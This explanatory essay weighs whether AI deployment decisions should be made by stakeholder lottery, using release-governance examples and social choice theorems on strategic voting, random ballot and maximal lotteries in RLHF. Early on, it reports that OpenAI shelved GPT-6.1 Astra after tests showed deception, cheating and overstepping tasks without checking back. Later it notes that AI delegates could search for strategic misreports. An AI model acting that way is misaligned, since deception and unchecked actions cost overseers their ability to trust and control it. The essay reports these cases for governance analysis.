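# Should Stakeholders Settle AI Deployment Decisions by Lottery?

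## What a lottery over AI deployments would decide

A deployment decision determines whether an AI developer makes a system available, to whom, when, and under what restrictions. The people it affects often disagree. A customer may want the new system now while a regulator wants another round of tests, and someone who will never use the system may still suffer if it helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Some researchers propose handling such disagreements with a formal procedure, in which software collects everyone's preferences and looks for a compromise. A few of these procedures don't choose a single policy, as an ordinary vote would, but assign a probability to each of several policies, and one is then picked at random. Whether a deployment decision should be made this way depends a good deal on what the random choice would decide.

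### Who decides on a release now

A developer can withhold a system, release it in stages, or open it to everyone from the first day. A staged release starts with a small group of users the developer knows and widens access as evidence comes in. A full release can mean offering the system as a product or, at its most open, publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone can then copy and nobody can recall. Safeguards vary too, so "staged release" covers a range of policies that differ in what the system refuses to do and how closely the developer watches its use. The developer may also have to decide again after launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling severe risks, requires a new review when a significant change, such as releasing a model's weights, makes the earlier one out of date. It also covers some systems that only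 the company's own staff use.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 combined several of these choices. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that the model, given the right tools, could find unknown security holes and build working attacks on them without human direction, even against many strongly defended targets. The company delayed parts of the development and release for several weeks to strengthen the protections. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers and outside developers to follow within days, while only a small group of trusted testers had access to its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI warned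 that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A security firm and a worried regulator could therefore want opposite changes to the safeguards and access rules.

On 28 September, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns during testing and that the launch had been planned for October. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) adds that the main improvement people expected was in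 handling tasks without human help. This ability made the model attractive to customers, but it was closely related to the behaviour that led OpenAI to withhold it, which is part of why reasonable stakeholders could have disagreed about what to do.

They had no vote, though. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision on release and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

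OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, says that OpenAI may seek advice from external experts and other stakeholders. It also rules out deployment when the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, unless further safeguards bring the risk down. It refers the reader to the older framework for who makes the decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising that older framework.

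Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for arrangements like this one. At level 0, a single authority decides alone. At level 1, a democratic process informs the authority. At level 2, the process produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it through a procedure fixed beforehand. From level 3 up, the decision is binding, and the two highest levels also transfer the power to start and redesign such processes. They suggest that a company might put the release of new models at level 2. OpenAI's written rules put it at level 0. Developers have gone a little further on other questions. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow, and Anthropic later used one clause from that exercise in training a model it deployed.

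OpenAI's published rules don't include drawing lots, and the company cited safety evidence for both of its September decisions. It is harder to establish whether another developer or a government has ever settled a release by lot, because OpenAI's documents are thin evidence about other organizations, and a small firm that chose between two launch plans by coin toss would have little reason to announce it. The safest assumption is that a stakeholder lottery over a major release would be new.

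### What AI mediation involves

In AI mediation, software takes a disagreement from the first questions to a decision, starting by eliciting preferences. It can ask each stakeholder to score every option, which is demanding, or it can present concrete proposals and record whether people accept them. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies the second method. Its program proposes mixtures of options, receives only yes-or-no answers, and uses them to work out each person's limit, with the aim of finding a mixture that every stakeholder approves. The paper uses yes-or-no answers because real approval processes work that way. A compliance team, for example, judges whether a proposal is acceptable without giving a complete account of its values.

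Somebody has to decide whom the software will ask. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public, and allow advocacy groups or regulators to speak for people who lack the technical knowledge. They also accept that some groups may deserve more weight than others on a given question, and argue that the weights should be chosen democratically. Software cannot make that choice neutrally, because any default, such as one person one vote, is already a choice of weights.

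The software then drafts options. If most objections to an open release concern hacking, it might propose a version that keeps the hacking-related abilities for vetted users, much as OpenAI did with Astra. This stage has more influence than it seems to, because stakeholders can only get an option that is on the list. Under some voting rules, a drafter can even change the result by listing three nearly identical versions of staged release, which split the support for it. Drafting can also help when no option meets everyone's minimum standard. Choo and colleagues argue that the right response then is to add safeguards or safer modes of operation rather than keep searching among the old options.

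In the bargaining stage, a stakeholder gives a software agent instructions and limits, and the agent negotiates on the stakeholder's behalf. For example, it might accept an earlier launch in return for closer monitoring. Where the rules allow lotteries, agents can also trade probabilities. One side might accept a somewhat higher chance of open release in return for a stronger safeguard.

Finally, a decision rule turns the preferences, or the bargain, into an outcome. Bachmann and colleagues observe that this step usually happens implicitly in AI development, or not at all. They want to make it explicit using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how conflicting preferences become a joint decision. Chance typically enters at this step, but it is optional, because the same software could elicit, draft and bargain, then leave the decision to a majority vote or the chief executive.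 A lottery can also be run without AI.

How binding the result is also matters more for a draw than for a vote. An executive who can veto any result can keep only the outcomes they like, which makes the published probabilities a very poor guide to which outcome will take effect. A veto limited to grounds fixed in advance undermines them less.

### Lotteries and the other uses of chance

An option is a deployment policy or system version under consideration. A lottery is a list of options with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. For example, a lottery might give staged release a probability of 0.7 and withholding a probability of 0.3. Staged release with probability 1 is also a lottery.

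To compare lotteries, most of the theory uses expected utility. Give each option a number for how much a stakeholder values it, and average the numbers using the probabilities as weights:

$$U = p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + \dots + p_mu_m$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of the first option, $u_1$ is its value to the stakeholder, and $m$ is the number of options. Someone who values the new system at 0.9 and the old one at 0.3 gets an expected utility of 0.6 from an even chance of each. The formula rests on the standard assumption that people weight each option's value in proportion to its probability, which leaves out any dislike of gambling itself.

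The same probabilities can be used in a one-off draw or a routing mixture. In a one-off draw, someone runs the lottery once and the chosen option applies to everybody. In a routing mixture, the system runs the lottery again for each request, so each option handles a fixed share of the traffic. Choo and colleagues give the example of sending 90% of traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a very robust fallback, and note that deployed systems often already include some kind of routing.

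Splitting requests between two models and drawing lots to choose one of them can have the same average risk but different outcomes. Suppose the riskier model gives a dangerous answer to 10 requests in every 10,000 and the fallback gives none. Routing 90% of requests to the riskier model produces about 9 dangerous answers per 10,000 requests. A one-off draw that gives the riskier model a 90% chance has the same average, but the actual rate will be either 10 or 0 for as long as the policy lasts. A stakeholder whose limit is 9 has good reason to accept the mixture and may well refuse the draw.

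Routing works only while the developer controls the servers, because once a model's weights are published, anyone who has them can run the model for every request. It also gives weak protection against people who repeat a request. If a risky version handles one request in ten and the router draws afresh each time, someone who sends the same request 22 times has about a 90% chance of reaching that version at least once.

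Sortition uses chance to choose the people who decide. Organisers usually sort a pool of volunteers by traits such as age and region, then draw from it so that the group resembles the population. Ovadya and colleagues describe a process that starts with a defined question and a population, and in which a representative subset of that population makes the decision. Citizens' assemblies are the best-known case. The draw is over before anyone discusses a policy, and the people it picks can hear evidence, change their minds and give reasons for what they choose. In a lottery over policies, chance picks the policy itself, so people can at most give reasons for the probabilities. Random ballot is easy to confuse with sortition because it also picks a person. It draws one stakeholder's ballot and adopts the first choice on it. But that person does not deliberate, and the effect is a lottery over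 policies in which each option's probability is its share of first choices.

A lottery can also be used only to break ties. If 50 stakeholders want one option and 50 want another, a fair coin toss treats all the stakeholders alike and both options alike, which no deterministic rule that always picks a single winner can do. This is still a one-off draw over policies, but it chooses only between tied options. A full lottery may adopt an option that most stakeholders oppose, so the argument for breaking ties by coin toss does not justify a full lottery.

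A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Under a lottery, a gain means a higher expected utility. Plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins, isn't strategyproof when there are three or more options, because someone whose favorite has no chance can do better by voting for their second choice. Strategyproofness matters more when software agents act on people's behalf, because an agent could search for misreports that help far more thoroughly than the person it represents.

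### An example with 100 stakeholders

Suppose 100 stakeholders must choose between releasing a new system openly, staging its release, and withholding it. They fall into three groups, and everyone values their favourite option at 1 and their least favourite at 0.

| Stakeholders | Ranking | Open | Staged | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | open, staged, withheld | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 35 | withheld, staged, open | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
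| 20 | staged, open, withheld | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers between 0 and 1 show how each group compares a guaranteed outcome with a draw between the other two. Each of the 45 who favour open release considers a guaranteed staged release exactly as good as a draw with an 80% chance of open release and a 20% chance of withholding. Each of the 35 who favour withholding would trade a guaranteed staged release for a draw between withholding and open release only if the chance of withholding were above 80%. The 20 who favour staging value their second choice less, and rate a guaranteed open release no higher than an even chance between staging and withholding.

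The values do not measure how much one person has at stake compared with another. Someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who would like a better coding assistant both give their favourite option a 1, and any rule that adds up scores across people counts the two as equal.

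## Theorems on honest reporting under random voting rules

One argument for a lottery is that it can remove the reasons ordinary votes give people to misreport what they want. Suppose the 100 stakeholders choose by plurality. If they all vote honestly, open release wins with 45 votes, ahead of withholding with 35 and staged release with 20. The 35 who favour withholding get their worst outcome, worth 0 to them. If they all vote for staged release instead, it beats open release by 55 to 45 and they each get 0.8. None of them can change the result alone if everyone else votes honestly, but once 25 have switched, open and staged release tie at 45, and one more switch makes staged release win.

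Switching to another voting rule that uses no chance generally does not remove this problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that use stakeholders' rankings, without chance, to pick a single winner, where at least three options can win and stakeholders may submit any ranking. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular stakeholder's favourite always wins.

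### Two cases that need no lottery

A deployment decision may not meet those conditions. If the only options are to release a system or withhold it, a simple majority vote is already strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option win. A lottery would give voters no more reason to be honest. However, a ballot with only these two options doesn't let people say that they want a staged release.

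Three options can also work if everyone's preferences fit a common scale. In the running example the options go from most open to most closed, and nobody ranks the middle one last. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The organisers can line up everyone's favourites in that order and adopt the one in the middle, say the 50th of the 100. The first 45 are for open release and the next 20 for staged release, so staged release wins for certain. Nobody gains by lying. For example, someone who favours open release already counts on the open side of the middle, so any other report could only move the result towards withholding.

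So if a developer's options lie on one scale, it can get honest reports and a compromise without a random draw. Many sets of deployment options probably don't fit on one scale. An advocate of open models might rank open release first, withholding second and staged release last, believing that staging gives a few large firms a head start. Under the middle-ballot rule, that person could sometimes gain by voting to withhold. Options that differ in both who gets access and how strict the safeguards are may have no natural order.

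### What chance makes possible

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the analysis to rules that turn rankings into a lottery. The theorem assumes that rankings have no ties, and it requires the rule to be strategyproof whatever values people place on the options, as long as those values match their rankings. Someone who ranks open release first, staged release second and withholding third must have no reason to lie, whether they value staged release at 0.8 or at 0.1.

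Every rule that meets this standard is a mixture of two kinds of component. A unilateral component depends on one stakeholder's ballot alone, and a duple component can only choose between two fixed options. The rule picks one component at random, with probabilities that no ballot can affect, and applies it.

When there are three or more options, most of these rules fail a modest further requirement called ex post efficiency, under which an option has no chance of winning if everyone prefers some other option to it. A duple component that chooses between staged release and withholding fails because everyone might prefer open release to both. A unilateral component passes only if it always picks its own stakeholder's favourite. It uses only that stakeholder's ballot, so it must give the same answer whatever the other ballots contain. If all the other ballots match that stakeholder's, any answer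 but the shared first choice is inefficient. The only rules left are random dictatorships, in which each stakeholder has a fixed chance of seeing their first choice adopted. If those chances are equal, the rule is random ballot.

Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a rule which respects unanimity and limits the role of chance is either manipulable or a dictatorship. A developer therefore can't expect honest ballots just from adding a slight random element to its ordinary vote.

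### What random ballot gains and costs

Random ballot is strategyproof because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and its first choice then takes effect. Naming anything but one's real favourite can therefore only do harm. In the example, open release has a 45% chance, withholding 35% and staged release 20%. If the 35 voters who favour withholding all switched to staged release, as worked under plurality, their expected utility would fall from 0.51 to 0.44.

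The rule that makes this honesty possible leaves everyone worse off than a guaranteed staged release would. The table also includes a rule that draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them.

| Stakeholders | Random ballot | Random pair, then majority vote | Staged release for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (open first) | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| 35 (withheld first) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
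| 20 (staged first) | 0.425 | 0.83 | 1 |

*Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) describes the general problem that voters may disagree sharply about the best option and agree on the second best, yet random ballot leaves no room for that compromise. Without the 20 stakeholders who rank it first, staged release would have no chance of being chosen, even though the other 80 all value it at 0.8. Random ballot still satisfies ex post efficiency, because each possible result is somebody's favourite. The loss appears only in expected utility before the draw, which is what ex ante efficiency evaluates.

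The two large groups could avoid the loss and each get 0.8 by both voting for staged release. But each group would get more by voting for its own favourite while the other voted for staged release (0.89 for the 45, or 0.87 for the 35). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. A binding agreement would solve it, which is a good reason to let stakeholders bargain before anyone draws a ballot.

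How much they lose depends on numbers that the rankings don't contain. A guaranteed staged release beats random ballot for both large groups only if the 45 value it above about 0.56 and the 35 above about 0.44. Below those values they would prefer random ballot, but their rankings would be the same. Asking for scores as well doesn't solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) cites several results showing that even when voters report utilities, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are still forms of random dictatorship. If a high score for staged release makes it more likely, the 45 have a reason to report 0.1 when their true value is 0.8. Rules that use reported scores to find a compromise, such as the Nash lottery, give voters the same reason to exaggerate, and so can training methods that learn from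 people's ratings of a model's answers.

Random ballot is also risky when one of the options is dangerous. If 99 stakeholders rank open release last and one ranks it first, random ballot still gives it a 1% chance. That may be tolerable when the choice is between two interfaces, but it is high for publishing weights that nobody can recall. The organisers can protect against this by striking unacceptable options from the menu before the vote, much as OpenAI's rules exclude deployments above its acceptable level of risk. Random ballot stays strategyproof as long as the ballots play no part in the screening.

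### How much compromise an honest rule can allow

The random-pair rule in the table, which Brandt and colleagues call the randomized Copeland rule, is also strategyproof, because nobody's ballot affects which pair is drawn and an honest vote is always best when there are only two options. Staged release wins both of its pairs and open release beats withholding, so staged release has a two-thirds chance of being chosen and open release has one third. All three groups do better than under random ballot.

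Its weakness is that it is not ex post efficient. Suppose all 100 stakeholders rank withholding first and staged release second. One time in three, the draw leaves out withholding, and staged release wins even though everybody would rather withhold. Adding an exception for unanimous agreement would give somebody a reason to lie, because Gibbard's theorem shows that a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity has to be a random dictatorship.

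Brandt and colleagues also proved limits on strategyproof rules. With at least three voters and three options, no such rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner, such as staged release in the example, a probability above $2/m$, where $m$ is the number of options. That limit is two thirds with three options and 20% with ten, where a blind draw would give each option 10%. Maximal lotteries always give a Condorcet winner probability 1, so they can't be strategyproof. Allowing a little inefficiency loosens the constraints only slightly. With three options, a strategyproof rule that never gives a unanimously rejected option more than a 1 in 30 chance must behave as a random dictatorship at least 90% of the time.

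### Asking for less honesty

Most attempts to escape these results weaken the definition of strategyproofness. Assuming that voters are uncertain how others will vote barely widens the choice of rules, at least for the kind of uncertainty that Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) studied in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*. They required only that honesty be a voter's best strategy on average when the voter thinks of the other rankings as independent draws from a single distribution, whatever that distribution is. They also required equal treatment of voters and a very mild form of unanimity, which a rule may violate with a small probability $\epsilon$. Any rule that meets these conditions gives every option nearly the same probability as random ballot does, with a gap at most proportional to $\epsilon$.

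Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, use a narrower definition of a successful lie than Gibbard's. Gibbard counts a lie as successful if it would help the voter under at least one set of utilities that fits their true ranking, while weak strategyproofness rules out only lies that would help under every such set. This weaker requirement allows some attractive rules, including the Condorcet rule, which always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every option an equal chance. In the example, this rule chooses staged release.

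But suppose the 45 valued staged release at 0.4. If 15 of them falsely ranked it last, it would tie with withholding at 50 votes each and stop being the Condorcet winner. Each option would then have a one-third chance, and the expected utility of the 45 would rise from 0.4 to 0.47. At their actual value of 0.8, the same lie would lower their expected utility to 0.6. Because the lie helps them under some utilities and hurts them under others, it does not violate weak strategyproofness.

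The definition also admits rules as close to plurality as one likes. One of them sets each option's probability in proportion to the tenth power of its first-choice votes. Honest ballots would give open release a chance of about 92%. If the 35 switched to staged release, that option would have an 88% chance, and their expected utility would rise from under 0.08 to about 0.7. This is practically the tactical vote that random rules were supposed to prevent. Brandt and Lederer count closeness to familiar rules as an advantage, and it may be one for an organiser, but the guarantee is of little use to stakeholders who know their own utilities.

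Even on these terms, they found no rule that is both ex post efficient and Condorcet-consistent, meaning that it always adopts a Condorcet winner, though they can get arbitrarily close. They proved that no rule giving equal chances to every option still in contention can have both properties when there are at least five options and an odd number of voters, five or more. They conjecture that no rule of any kind can.

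Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, studies which voters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences under a given rule. One of the proposed rules adopts any option that more than half the voters rank first, and otherwise gives an equal chance to each option with at least one first-choice vote. With three options, valued at 1 for the best and 0 for the worst, it is strategyproof for everyone who values their second choice at 0.5 or less. The 20 voters in the example just meet this condition, but the others do not. Honest ballots give each option a one-third chance, which is worth 0.6 to the 35. If they all vote for staged release, their second choice, it gets a majority and they receive 0.8.

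Another of Lederer's rules adopts an option when all but $k$ voters rank it first and otherwise uses random ballot. It is strategyproof for voters who satisfy

$$u(1)-u(2) \ge k\,\bigl(u(2)-u(m)\bigr),$$

where $u(1)$, $u(2)$ and $u(m)$ are the values of a voter's best, second-best and worst options. If ten dissenters are too few to block a near-unanimous choice, a voter's second choice must be worth no more than 1/11, or about 0.09. Condorcet-consistent rules fare worse. With three options the Condorcet rule is strategyproof only for people who value the middle one at exactly 0.5, and with four or more Lederer proves that no such rule works for any utilities if it has to treat all rankings alike, apart from a few very small electorates.

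Lederer concludes that manipulation comes mainly from voters who are nearly indifferent between some options. A voter who values a compromise at 0.8 is one of them, because they like it almost as much as their favourite. Considering only voters with one clear favourite therefore helps most when a compromise is worth little to them.

Caragiannis, Frank and Roy (2025), in *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, drop expected utility altogether. In their model each person sets aside the worst outcomes, up to some total probability $h$, and judges the lottery by the worst option that remains. Someone with $h = 1/2$ sees an even draw between their favourite and their least favourite as no different from a guarantee of the favourite. For three options, Caragiannis and colleagues found efficient, strategyproof rules that aren't dictatorships, provided everyone's $h$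 falls in a suitable range:

| Everyone's $h$ | Strategyproof and efficient rule | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Only a deterministic dictatorship | The dictator's favourite |
| From 1/3 to below 1/2 | A majority's first choice, else an option nobody ranks last, else equal chances (one voter breaks exact ties) | Staged release |
| From 1/2 to below 2/3 | An even draw between the two options with most first choices | Open or withheld, 50% each |
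| 2/3 or more | Equal chances for all three | One third each |

The middle range of $h$ gives the compromise that random ballot misses, but it requires stakeholders to disregard sizable risks. A regulator who fears that an open release could end in catastrophe will not disregard a one-in-three chance of it. For decisions with serious risks, values of $h$ near 0 seem more realistic, and there the model leads back to dictatorship. The general case, in which stakeholders have $h$ values from different ranges, is still an open problem.

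Splitting the decision into stages, where a mediator draws a shortlist and leaves the final choice for later, doesn't help much either. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, studied such rules when they respect unanimity. If voters can hold different beliefs about which shortlisted option will win, the only strategyproof rules are random dictatorships. If they expect each shortlisted option to have an equal chance, a strategyproof rule can also draw two voters and shortlist both their favourites. A somewhat wider class exists for exactly three options and at least four voters, but even then a compromise that is nobody's first choice never reaches the shortlist.

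### When stakeholders are indifferent

The theorem's assumption of strict rankings is often unrealistic. A hospital that cares only about whether strangers can use a model's hacking abilities has no reason to prefer one plan that locks those abilities over another. The usual way to extend random ballot to tied favourites is random serial dictatorship, which puts the stakeholders in random order. The first keeps only their favourite options, the next keeps their favourites among those, and so on through the last stakeholder. If several options remain, a random draw gives each an equal chance. The rule is still strategyproof and ex post efficient.

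It can still waste probability, as Brandl and colleagues show with four voters and four options, here called plans A to D:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and C tied, then B, then D |
| 2 | B and D tied, then A, then C |
| 3 | A, D, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |

If voter 2 goes first and voter 3 second, voter 2 narrows the options to B and D, and voter 3 chooses D, which voters 1 and 4 both rank last. Across all possible orders, A and B each win with probability 5/12, and C and D each win with probability 1/12. A coin toss between A and B would give all four voters a higher expected utility, for any utilities consistent with their rankings.

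Brandl and colleagues proved that, with at least four voters and four options, any extension of random ballot to handle ties that treats all voters alike and all options alike must either waste probability in this way or fail even weak strategyproofness. A later result drops the requirement that the rule extend random ballot. Its original proof, found by computer, covered 47 sets of preferences and took 14 pages, and researchers verified it with a proof-checking program. Brandt and Lederer have since found a proof that needs 13 sets and less than two pages. They also show that, with at least three voters and three options, if a weakly strategyproof, ex post efficient rule gives equal chances to all the options still in contention, those options are always favourites of the same one or two voters.

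An organiser who mainly wants honest answers can still use random serial dictatorship, and its waste may be small in practice. Requiring strict rankings would avoid the issue only on paper, because some stakeholders would have to invent preferences they don't have.

### When an AI delegate does the reporting

The theorems still apply if an AI delegate votes for a stakeholder, because the proofs don't depend on who or what fills in the ballot. They also apply if a negotiation replaces the ballot. Gibbard derived the 1973 result from a theorem about game forms, which are procedures where each participant chooses a move and the moves together determine the outcome. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard 1978) covers game forms that end in a lottery and have finite numbers of players, options and moves. A negotiation between programs fits that description if it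 limits the length and number of messages. Such a negotiation can give every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it is again a mixture of unilateral and duple parts.

Delegation also lets stakeholders misreport their preferences to their delegates, in addition to any misreporting by the delegates when they vote. The theorems apply to the whole arrangement, because the delegates and the voting rule together turn stated preferences into a lottery. If the arrangement respects unanimity and isn't a random dictatorship, some stakeholder will sometimes gain by misleading their own delegate, even if the delegates vote tactically for them. For example, if other delegates give way to one that refuses to compromise, a stakeholder who values staged release at 0.8 can gain by telling their own delegate that it is worth 0.1. An organiser could inspect the delegates' code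 and insist that they report truthfully, but that wouldn't reveal whether the stakeholders' instructions were honest.

Delegates would probably make manipulation much more common, since many people don't bother with tactical voting and software can search for useful lies on their behalf. A company that supplied delegates to all 35 opponents of release could also switch their votes together, which is hard for people to arrange among themselves. This wouldn't help them under random ballot, where no individual can gain by lying, because Lederer shows that a group with the same preferences then can't gain by lying together. Weak strategyproofness offers little protection, since a delegate that has its client's utilities can calculate whether ranking staged release last would benefit the client.

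A practical advantage of random ballot is that a delegate needs to get only the stakeholder's first choice right, and the stakeholder can easily check it. Its weak point is registration, because the theorems assume a fixed list of voters but delegates are easy to copy. A few extra ballots matter in a plurality vote only when the result is close, but under random ballot each one raises the stakeholder's chance of being drawn. If there were 100 stakeholders with one ballot each, a stakeholder who registered nine extra delegates would hold 10 of 109 ballots, and their chance would rise from 1% to about 9%.

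## Random voting rules inside AI training

Random ballot gives stakeholders no reason to lie, but it can pass over a compromise that nearly all of them like. The maximal lottery adopts any option that wins every head-to-head vote, but stakeholders can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. Several researchers have proposed the maximal lottery as a target for training language models, because the people who rate a model's answers often disagree. This is probably the closest thing AI development has to a precedent for deciding by lottery.

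### How a maximal lottery works

Take a majority vote between each pair of options and record the margin, meaning the number of people who prefer the row option minus the number who prefer the column option. For the 100 stakeholders in the running example, the margins are:

| | Open | Staged | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | −10 | +30 |
| Staged | +10 | 0 | +30 |
| Withheld | −30 | −30 | 0 |

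Now treat the table as a game. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number where they meet (a negative number means the row player pays). Whatever one wins the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. Players may also choose at random, and a maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does:

$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\,M_{ij}\,q_j \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q$$

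Here $M_{ij}$ is the margin of option $i$ over option $j$. In the example, the row player should always pick staged release because its row has no negative numbers. The maximal lottery therefore gives staged release probability 1. A Condorcet winner always gets probability 1, so apart from ties the rule uses chance only when no option beats all the others.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every individual has a sensible ranking. Suppose 99 stakeholders form three equal groups. The first ranks open release first, then staged release, then withholding. The second ranks them staged, withheld, open, and the third ranks them withheld, open, staged. Open release beats staged release by 66 to 33, staged release beats withholding by 66 to 33, and withholding beats open release by the same score. As in rock, paper, scissors, the only strategy that no other can beat on average is to choose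 each option with probability one third.

The probabilities are less obvious when the margins in a cycle are unequal. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) describes 100 delegates choosing among four budgets. Budget A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10, while D gets no probability. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C gets two thirds and A and B get a sixth each. If the 20 delegates who rank B just above A swapped them, A's margin over B would rise to 80, but A's probability would fall from a sixth to a tenth and C's would rise to four fifths. Voting theorists call this a failure of monotonicity.

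The main theoretical argument for maximal lotteries is that they follow from a short list of axioms. Brandl and Brandt require anonymity, so that all voters count alike, and Pareto optimality, so that society prefers one outcome to another if nobody likes it less and somebody likes it more. They also require independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that how society compares outcomes built from some of the options may depend only on how individuals compare those outcomes. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule except a dictatorship can satisfy the last two axioms when it must put three or more options in a consistent order. Brandl and Brandt avoid this result by allowing lotteries over the options as outcomes and letting society's preferences form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They assume that preferences over lotteries are continuous (a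 tiny change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference), convex (if one lottery is better than another, any blend of the two is also better than the worse one), and satisfy a symmetry condition. Exactly one rule then satisfies the axioms, and its top choices are the maximal lotteries.

However, the theorem makes the unusual assumption that each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better result when each is drawn once. One of the 35 who favour withholding would then choose a 51% chance of withholding and a 49% chance of open release over a guaranteed staged release, although the gamble is worth 0.51 to them and the guarantee 0.8. If people follow expected utility instead, Brandl and Brandt show that the axioms are compatible only when everyone sorts the options into two classes, good and bad, in which case the rule becomes approval voting. The uniqueness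 result is therefore a weak reason to use maximal lotteries where some outcomes are much worse than others.

Voters can also gain by lying under maximal lotteries, and a lie can create the cycle that makes the outcome random. Suppose all 45 supporters of open release falsely rank staged release last. Withholding now beats staged release by 60 votes, and the maximal lottery changes from certain staged release to 60% open, 30% staged and 10% withheld. The expected utility of the 45 rises from 0.8 to 0.84, and that of the 35 falls from 0.8 to 0.34. Even the last of the 45 to switch gains slightly.

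### Why ordinary preference training resembles a Borda count

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and the language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers. Most reward models assume that the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$ is $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability.

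With unlimited data, and with each answer free to take any score, the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\text{average win rate of } y = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages over the answers that $y$ might face. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the answers with the best average win rates get the highest scores. Ranking by average win rate is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give this proof and trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. They add that many developers first reduce the labels on each comparison to a majority vote. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests an answer wins.

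*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red scores 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so ordinary training steers the model towards red, although three of the five people put blue first.

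They count this as a failure, but whether it is one depends on how strongly people feel. Red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people. If the three who prefer blue value red at 0.8, red is worth 4.4 in total and blue 3. A panel deciding on a release might well want the option that nobody hates. In the running example, the Borda count chooses staged release, with 120 points to 110 for open release and 70 for withholding. The more serious complaint is that the result depends on green. All five people rank green below red, yet removing it makes blue win by 3 to 2. Whoever drafts the menu could therefore decide the result by adding an option that nobody wants.

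Voters can exploit the same weakness. If two of the three blue supporters falsely rank red below green, red drops to 5 points and blue wins with 6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this incentive as a design problem for the whole feedback process, because annotators answer strategically once they understand how a developer combines their answers.

### Training a model towards a maximal lottery

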